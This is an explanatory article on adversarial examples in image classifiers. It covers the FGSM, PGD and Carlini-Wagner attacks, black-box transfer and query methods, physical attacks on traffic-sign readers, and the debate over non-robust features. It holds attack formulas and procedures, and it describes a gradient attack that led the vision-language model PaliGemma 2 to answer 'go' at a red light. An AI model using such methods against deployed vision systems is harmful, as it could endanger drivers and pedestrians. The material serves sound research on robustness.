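# Adversarial examples in computer vision: why deep networks stay fragile, and whether the paradigm is at fault

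## What is an adversarial example, and what is it said to prove?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still give it the original label. In computer vision, this means changing a picture's pixel values, often too faintly for anyone to notice. Researchers first described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and it persists in newer networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) examines it in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines it in convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition.

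Researchers agree that the effect is real but disagree about what it proves. Some take it as a sign that the basic approach to machine vision is wrong and that current kinds of networks will never perceive reliably. Others see a defect in how people train these networks, which better training can remove.

### How a network classifies a picture

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a dataset used in much of the work on this subject, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is 3,072 numbers. The dataset has 60,000 images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet, the other standard dataset, has full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Many early experiments used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

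An image classifier is a function that turns such a list of numbers into a list of probabilities, one per class, and the most probable class becomes the label. A feedforward network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer, never back to an earlier one.

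The weights, also called parameters, start out random. Training adjusts them with the help of a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step the opposite way, takes a fresh batch of images and repeats. With θ for the parameters, x for an image and y for its correct label, the aim of training is to

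minimise over θ: the average of loss(θ, x, y) over the training images.

The same calculus works on pixels. An attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a small change δ to one image that drives the loss up:

maximise over δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y), with the size of δ at most ε.

### What counts as small, and what counts as robust

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and the size of a change is measured with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets the attacker move each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, on a scale where each value runs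 from 0 to 1.

Both norms are imperfect proxies for whether a person would still give the picture the same label. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) list small rotations and shifts among the natural changes that limits on these norms fail to capture.

A budget is one part of a threat model, the statement of what an attacker knows and may change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes attackers ranging from white-box, who know everything about the model including its parameters, to black-box, who can only send it inputs and see its outputs.

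Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. By the strict definition in the Stanford course slides *Adversarial Learning*, an image counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly after every permitted change. Experimenters can rarely check every change, so they run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might have caused more errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The best-known defence, adversarial training, generates new attacks on the training images throughout training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly.

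### The discovery

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the first to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words in a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published as a conference paper in 2013) extended the idea to nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient. Its main target was software that detects malicious PDF files. Adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a malicious file past a linear detector. Biggio, Corona and colleagues also altered a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier labelled it a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. They limited how far the attacker could alter a digit but did not try to hide the changes from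 people.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced changes too small to see in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, released that December, and coined the term "adversarial example". They took photographs that AlexNet, the network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet competition set off the boom in deep learning, classified correctly. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In their best-known set of pictures they chose "ostrich", and AlexNet gave that label to every altered photograph. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

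Random noise does far less damage. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much of it to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, networks still classified about half correctly. Tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The altered images also transferred, meaning that they fooled other networks, even some trained on entirely different images. The transfer rate varied widely, from 2% to 87% between pairs of small digit classifiers. Still, the researchers had expected each network's errors to come from chance details of its own training run, and the overlap led them to write of "intrinsic blind spots" in networks that learn by gradient descent.

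### Piekniewski's argument

In his 2016 blog post *Adversarial red flag*, Filip Piekniewski draws the much larger conclusion that deep networks have only "rudimentary" perception. He was working with colleagues on a different design for machine vision, and had just run an off-the-shelf network on street and office video. It caught the gist of a scene but occasionally made serious mistakes. He then made adversarial examples against VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, starting from three photographs and a plain grey image. Other writers treated such pictures as a security problem, which he considered a small part of a larger problem with how these systems perceive. His argument has five parts, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

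In his view, the networks respond to isolated textures and low-level features, and ignore light and shadow, three-dimensional form, how the features fit together in space, and what happened a moment before. He partly blames pooling, a step in convolutional networks that summarises a patch of neighbouring values in one number and so discards exact position. Such a system may be good enough to sort a photo library, but a self-driving car, he writes, must not mistake a pattern of dust on the windshield for an Indian elephant.

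He grants that adversarial training "may certainly improve things a bit" by finding a network's weakest points, but he argues that it can never fix them all because it can cover only a few of the images that fool the network. Even at CIFAR-10's small size, there are around 10 to the power of 7,400 possible images, and he thinks it almost certain that fooling images far outnumber proper ones, though the post gives no count or proof of this.

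Because most convolutional networks are purely feedforward, one can trace the gradient from the output back to the weights, which is how the networks learn, or all the way back to the pixels, which is how an attacker fools them. Piekniewski concludes, as his personal opinion, that the feedforward design both makes the networks trainable and causes the adversarial problem. The way attacks work shows that gradients make a fooling image easy to find, but he does not argue separately in the post for the further claim that such images exist at all because of the feedforward design.

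His argument relies heavily on a comparison with human vision. People make visual mistakes too, since a flat image never fully determines the three-dimensional scene behind it. But the illusions that fool people look nothing like the pictures that fool networks, which suggests to him that "we might be on a wrong path with vision altogether". He would find it more reassuring if machines fell for the same illusions as we do.

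The last part of Piekniewski's argument is a remedy, a system that he and his colleagues had proposed. It is fully recurrent, which means that signals also travel back from later stages to earlier ones. It consists of associative memory units that need not learn by backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a layered network. Piekniewski presents the system as a new approach to perception in general, but the post reports no test of it against adversarial examples. He thinks so few people were looking in this direction because the field, after heavy investment and a good deal of hype, was reluctant to admit that it might have reached a dead end.

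### The case for repair

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call the criticism of deep networks as vulnerable to adversarial examples "somewhat misguided". Simple linear classifiers have the same weakness and, unlike deep networks, cannot overcome it. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a feedforward network with even one hidden layer can approximate any function as closely as one likes, including functions that resist small perturbations, provided that the layer is large enough. A robust feedforward network therefore exists in principle, but whether training can find it is an open question. Nothing in the ordinary training procedure requires the network to resist attack.

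The MIT lecture notes develop the point about the objective. Training minimises the average loss over natural images. Adversarial perturbations are anything but random, and natural images almost never contain them, so a network can have an excellent average and still fail at every one of these points. For Mądry and colleagues this reveals a gap between what people optimise a model to do and what they assume it will learn along the way, and it need not count as a failure of the model itself. The repair is to write the attacker into the objective:

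minimise over θ: the average, over the training images, of the highest loss(θ, x + δ, y) that any permitted δ can produce.

If the worst-case loss is low, the counting argument no longer applies within the budget. Training doesn't have to visit the fooling images one by one, because the loss at every other permitted change is no higher than the loss at the worst one. The approach therefore depends on whether training can find those worst cases and learn from them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue from experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that it can, and conclude that "secure neural networks are within reach". But they add that a robust network needs considerably more capacity than an ordinary one, because a boundary that keeps a margin around every image is more complicated than one that merely separates the images.

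The data may also be at fault. In a later set of lecture slides, *Machine Learning*, Mądry cites a theorem about an artificial classification problem in which a single training example is enough for over 99% clean accuracy, but the number needed for any useful robustness grows with the number of input dimensions. Mądry also addresses the comparison with human illusions. Natural images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. People do not use these patterns, but a network trained only to maximise accuracy has no reason to ignore them. We should therefore expect machines and people to err on different pictures, and the way to bring them closer is to restrict what a network may rely on while it learns.

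This camp acknowledges that the repair has drawbacks. Mądry says it requires larger models, harder optimisation and more data, and may reduce accuracy on unaltered images. He also says researchers need to rethink how they do machine learning. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a trade-off close to Piekniewski's, between networks that are easy to train and networks that resist attack. Piekniewski blames the feedforward design, while they blame the nearly linear behaviour that designers build into networks to make training easier. They think better optimisation methods may one day remove the trade-off.

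If the objective, the data or the scale is to blame, robust accuracy should keep rising as researchers change them without changing the basic design. If Piekniewski is right, it should stall well short of human reliability, and recurrent systems should hold up better under the same budget and equally strong attacks. Both positions could also be partly right, since networks may well rely on texture, as he says, but only because their training rewards it.

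## How does a gradient lead to an image that fools a network?

With the weights frozen, backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss would change as that value increases. Computing them all takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

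The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* traces both the success and the weakness of deep networks to their being differentiable. A recurrent system that is differentiable from output to input also gives an attacker a gradient, so the ease of finding fooling images is not by itself a reason to blame feedforward networks in particular, as Piekniewski does.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

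Close to any point, a smooth function is nearly a straight line. If g is the list of pixel gradients and n the number of pixel values, then for a small change δ

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker may set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the others are, and so can maximise the sum one term at a time. A term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then adds ε times the absolute value of gᵢ to the loss. Only the sign of each gradient affects the choice. The best change under the straight-line approximation is therefore

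δ = ε · sign(g).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, unless the gradient there is zero. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, it made a small deep network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily. On an ImageNet photograph, changing each value by about one brightness step was enough to change GoogLeNet's label.

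### Why tiny changes add up

Consider the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one pixel value by the full budget shifts the score by about 0.0003. If the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, all the shifts point the same way:

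3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the signs are random, about half the shifts cancel the other half. The typical total, one standard deviation, grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The ratio of the signed change's effect on the score to that of typical random noise is √3,072, or about 55, regardless of the weights' size or the budget. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that a picture shows a cat and not a dog, the signed change lowers a 60% probability of "cat" to about 36%, while typical random noise leaves it within about half a percentage point of 60%. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the ratio rises to about 388.

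Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the score can shift by ε·m·n, where ε is the budget per pixel, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of pixels. With ε fixed, the possible shift grows with the number of pixels. They tested the rule on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, for which FGSM is exact. FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

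The same arithmetic explains why random noise does little harm and why training on it gives little protection against adversarial images. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images. Training on FGSM images brought the error down to 17.9%.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

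The straight-line approximation is reliable only near the point where the attacker computed the gradient. By the edge of the budget, the slope may have changed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore split the one large step into many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry and colleagues combined this with a random starting point in projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows:

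1. Choose a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at that point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Bring any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and keep all values within the valid brightness range.
5. Return to the second step and repeat a set number of times.

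As a formula, with xₜ for the image after t steps and Π for the correction in step 4,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

For the L-infinity norm, the correction clips each pixel to within the budget of its original value. If a pixel started at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the budget is 8, a step to 110 is clipped to 108.

Mądry and colleagues measured the gain on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist PGD. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 56.1% under FGSM at 8/255. Seven PGD steps reduced accuracy to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* notes that PGD's advantage over FGSM is especially large against networks trained to be robust.

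Taking more steps eventually stops raising the loss. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports attacks on small classifiers of clothing pictures, with steps a quarter the size of the budget, in which the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal and none was exceptionally high. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would find images with much higher loss. Their evidence cannot rule out rare points that gradients do not lead to. Testers now generally use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks, instead of a single PGD run.

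### Choosing the wrong answer

The attacks described so far push the image away from its correct label without choosing which wrong label replaces it. ImageNet has many similar classes, so the network may only mistake one breed of sled dog for another. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and takes gradient steps that reduce the loss for that label.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, took up the form of the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had used, a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t:

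minimise over δ: size of δ + c · f(x + δ),

where f(x′) = max( highest Z(x′)ᵢ among the other labels − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Z stands for the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. While another label leads, f is positive, and reducing it raises the target's score relative to its strongest rival. Once the target leads by the margin κ, f stops falling, and only shrinking the change can improve the result. The constant c sets the balance between lowering f and keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner test different values of c to find the smallest that still produces the wrong label.

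The logits matter because probabilities barely change with the image when a network is nearly certain. In Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the gradient of an objective based on probabilities averaged about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. An attacker who follows this gradient gets almost no guidance at the start. Some defences have seemed to work only because they shrank gradients in this way, a problem called gradient masking.

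On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target labels, Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack succeeded every time, with an average change of about one and a half brightness levels. FGSM reached the target label for only 2% of the photographs, however large a change it was allowed, although it could always produce some wrong label with a change of about one level. A single step is therefore enough to make an ordinary network misclassify an image, but getting it to choose a particular label out of a thousand generally takes repeated adjustments.

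The method also works on newer systems. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes a PGD attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model that answers questions about pictures. The model was shown a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. The attack's objective was the difference between the logits for "go" and "stop", and by the eighth of twenty steps "go" was well ahead. Because the model can produce any word, the same procedure could also make it answer "eject".

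### Is the network too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the arithmetic of the linear classifier also explains why deep networks can be fooled. Most modern networks use units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A network of such units is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the space of images, and its slope changes only where the regions meet. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such networks are still linear enough overall for thousands of small changes to add up.

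Their account predicts that a single step along the gradient should be enough to fool a network. It also covers simple linear classifiers, unlike earlier explanations based on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Finally, it predicts that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction and found that once the label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range.

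They also tested radial basis function units, each of which responds strongly only near one stored pattern. A shallow network of these units misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits, but its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, however, and the related deeper networks they tried failed to fit their training data whenever they were nonlinear enough to resist attack.

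Later measurements only partly fit the linear account. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from original images to their adversarial versions and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions, and that the network's output bends more often in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account. The finding refutes the strict version, in which both images share one linear region. A looser version can survive, because the logit may still rise fairly steadily if the bends are slight, and counting them does not measure how sharp they are.

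Training can also make the bends in the loss matter more. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images at large budgets learned to classify that narrow set of images and showed no robustness to PGD. If the loss had stayed nearly linear within the budget, networks that resisted FGSM would also have resisted PGD. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image.

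The larger gap is that a network can have linear parts without being fragile. Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with and without adversarial training. The ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM at a budget of 0.3. The adversarially trained network classified 95.6% correctly under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they tried. Both networks had the same parts, so the difference must lie in their weights.

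In the worked example, the worst-case shift depends on how the weights are spread across the image. The 3,072 weights of 0.01 have a combined Euclidean length of about 0.55. If training had concentrated the same length in just 30 pixels, the worst-case shift within the budget would be about 0.095, a tenth of the original figure. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar change in their adversarially trained network, whose weights became much more localised. Their formula gives the worst-case shift for a given set of weights, but it does not explain why ordinary training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

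### Why hiding the weights is no cure

Keeping a network's weights secret is not an adequate defence, even though all of these attacks need a gradient. An attacker can build or download another network, called a surrogate, compute adversarial examples on it, and rely on those examples transferring to the target. The surrogate need not closely resemble the target. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work that trained a surrogate with only black-box access to the target.

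When an adversarial example transfers, the two models often assign it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this by arguing that all these networks resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data, so their weights point in similar directions. A radial basis network agreed with the deep one only 54.3% of the time, which fits the explanation, though they say it does not account for every shared mistake. Others attribute transfer to patterns in the data that all networks learn, or to similarities in how networks store features.

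Transfer attacks are less reliable than direct ones, and their success depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, using seven PGD steps computed on three different networks. Accuracy fell to 50.0% with the target's own gradients, to 64.2% with those of a separately trained copy that was also adversarially trained, and only to 86.0% with those of an ordinarily trained copy. An attacker can improve the odds of transfer by aiming for a wide margin on the surrogate, which is the purpose of κ in Carlini and Wagner's objective. With κ at zero, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, the altered image only just crosses into the wrong class, and any slight further change may undo the attack.

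An attacker without a surrogate can also estimate the gradient from the target's outputs. If the system reports probabilities, the attacker can submit one copy of the image with a single pixel value slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered. The difference between the two outputs, divided by the distance between the two pixel values, approximates the gradient for that value. A whole CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries per gradient. Changing many pixels at once in random patterns and averaging the results takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists transfer, queries and surrogates as the basis of black-box attacks. Keeping the model secret makes an attack slower and less certain, and an operator can limit each user's queries, but neither measure removes the adversarial examples.

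### From pixels to printed pictures

Someone trying to fool a camera can't set every pixel exactly, as a digital attacker can, because paper, ink, lighting and the lens all alter the picture. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples survive these alterations. They changed ImageNet photographs to fool the Inception v3 network, without allowing for the effects of printing. They then printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the network. The table gives the network's accuracy under three attacks at a budget of 16/255.

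| Attack | Altered image, digital file | Altered image, photographed | Clean image, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Small repeated steps, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Small repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

FGSM remained almost as effective after the images were printed. The most effective digital attack became the least effective in print, probably because its finer adjustments depended on exact pixel values. In a further test, which used only pictures on which the digital attack had already succeeded with high confidence, accuracy on the photographed FGSM images fell to 5.1%. Some printed images also fooled a phone app that ran a different model. The conditions were mild, however. Each experiment used 102 images, with normal indoor light and the camera held roughly straight on, and in the measured tests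 the attacker knew all the model's weights.

In a newer version of the experiment, reported in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), printing destroyed the effect of ordinary FGSM and PGD changes at budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. When the attack instead computed its loss from the network's predictions on the physical version of each picture, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. That test used only six images and one model of phone.

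Many physical attacks use a conspicuous patch or sticker instead of invisible changes, but a person would still read the object the same way. NVIDIA built such patches for its traffic-light example and judged them too brittle to work as real stickers because they depended on exact placement and lighting. The usual remedy is to compute the patch over many random shifts, rotations and brightness changes, so that it works on average across them.

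Road tests have given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, made without access to its model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They computed patches on public models, then put them on stop signs and speed-limit signs to keep the cars from detecting the signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, giving an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, the attack worked every time against certain functions.

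Wang and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to memory. Once one of these systems detects a sign, it generally keeps the result until the car has passed, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If the moments were independent, a patch that worked 90% of the time would succeed at all 20 of 20 moments only about 12% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because one success is enough. Piekniewski complained that networks don't use what happened a moment before. In these systems, a simple memory around the network blocks many attacks, but it also preserves errors and doesn't fix the weakness in the network itself.

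Results for whole driving systems are also mixed. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail but had no effect once tracking, planning and control were running. It also cites road-surface patches that steered an automated lane-keeping system out of its lane before a driver could react.

Some visual tricks work without a gradient or even a neural network. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes researchers projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A following car that estimated distance with two cameras registered part of the vehicle as closer than it was, which was enough to trigger braking. The announcement gives no success rates. It reports the same weakness in conventional depth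 algorithms and in learned models, so a trick that works on a car is not necessarily evidence against deep learning.

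## Do networks rely on real patterns that people cannot see?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the weights that attackers exploit to the data. They set out to show that standard datasets contain the kind of pattern Mądry describes in his lecture slides, one that predicts the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Reversing such a pattern changes the evidence the network relies on without changing anything a person relies on.

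### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a single number. A feature might measure how furry a picture looks, or it might be a weighted sum of pixel values that means nothing to a person. They state their definitions for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

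A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to every image:

average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) that any permitted δ can produce ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its correlation falls below zero under attack, so it becomes evidence for the wrong class.

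An invented example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, pixel values average 0.01 above mid-grey in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single value gives the right class about 52% of the time, but the sum of all 3,072 values gives it 99.7% of the time, because the random variation largely cancels out. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can shift them all by three times the size of the signal and make the sum indicate the wrong class virtually every time. Under the definition, the feature's correlation with the label falls from 0.94 to about −2.0.

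Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already used the distinction between robust and non-robust features to prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict (*There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, 2018).

### Keeping only the robust features

Nobody can pick such features out of real photographs by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They built a new version of the CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

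1. Train a network adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, record the activations in the last layer before the output. The network's classification depends only on these numbers.
3. Pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations.
4. Give the adjusted image the label of the first one.

Because the starting image is random, anything left of it is unrelated to the new label. In principle, the only useful features in the new dataset are those that the robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this dataset in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested it on natural images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one.

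| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, natural images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, natural images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

These budgets are small. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over an image, moves each value by a little over two of the 255 brightness steps. Even so, the difference between the first and third rows is large, and only the data can account for it. Ilyas and colleagues got the same pattern when the new network had a different architecture from the filter. The fragility of a feedforward network trained by gradient descent therefore depends partly on its training data, so the design alone cannot be to blame.

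However, the filtered data did not replace adversarial training. Making the dataset still required an adversarially trained network, and at the larger budget the new network kept less than a third of that network's robust accuracy.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough for classification. Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinarily trained network and chose a target class for each training image. They altered the image with 100 steps of PGD so that the network assigned it to that class, limiting the change to an L2 norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and replaced its true label with the target. To a person, the altered images look like normal photographs with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

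They made two versions. In the first, they chose the targets at random, so a picture's visible content was almost no help in predicting its label. In the second, the target for each class was the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects.

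| Training data | Accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on natural Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising because the visible content there was misleading. A network that relied on what people see would have learned that things with whiskers and pointed ears are deer, and would have mislabeled nearly every natural photograph. Instead, the CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. The only link in its training pictures between the label "cat" and real cats was the faint perturbation that Ilyas and colleagues had added to pictures of something else.

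The result reversed when the researchers built the shifted dataset with an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on this dataset gave the correct label to 5.8% of natural images and the shifted label to 65.5%. Small perturbations could not reverse the features that the robust network used, so the new network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. The original result also held on a separately collected set of CIFAR-10 test images, where the networks trained on random and shifted labels scored 55% and 44%, so luck with one test set is unlikely to explain it.

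Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn the same brittle patterns, so an attack that reverses a pattern for one will reverse it for the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the argument by analogy with software, where different hastily written programs are unlikely to have the same bug.

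### A fault in the objective

On this account, the network did what its objective rewarded. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They call adversarial vulnerability a "human" phenomenon because people decide which changes to an image should not affect its label.

The experiments support Mądry's answer to Piekniewski's point about illusions. But Ilyas and colleagues still place some blame on the field, calling the vulnerability a fundamental consequence of the dominant supervised learning paradigm, in which networks learn from labelled examples with accuracy as the only goal. If they are right, better engineering under the same objective would not solve the problem. They propose building human preferences into training, and see adversarial training as one way to do so.

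Ilyas and colleagues work this out exactly for a simple problem, telling apart two overlapping clouds of points. A classifier trained in the ordinary way learns how far the data vary in each direction and treats even a tiny shift as strong evidence where they vary little. An attacker who can shift a point equally far in any direction exploits those sensitive directions. Adversarial training blends the learned measure of distance with the attacker's, giving the attacker's more weight as the allowed shift grows. This makes the classifier less sensitive in those directions, but it also discards information that does predict the label. They suggest that this is why robust networks need more training examples, since they can learn less from each picture.

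### Adversarial examples that carry no pattern

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to each in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Most of the commenters accepted the experiments but disputed how much they proved.

In the random-label version, a perturbation might add a faint trace of visible features, such as a little more blue in a picture relabelled "plane". The new network could then be learning robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-label data, it reached 23.5% accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images, well above chance. This is a lower bound on how much robust features leak into the data, because more complex ones might leak more. Trained on the shifted-label data, the classifier reached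 only 6.8%, below chance, as expected if the robust features pointed to the wrong class. Goh concluded that the shifted-label result is stronger evidence and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of it.

The formal definition held up less well. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh showed that adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one produces a mixture that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues conceded the gap but argued that their experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part, so a network trained on the shifted labels would associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on natural images, which their networks did not do.

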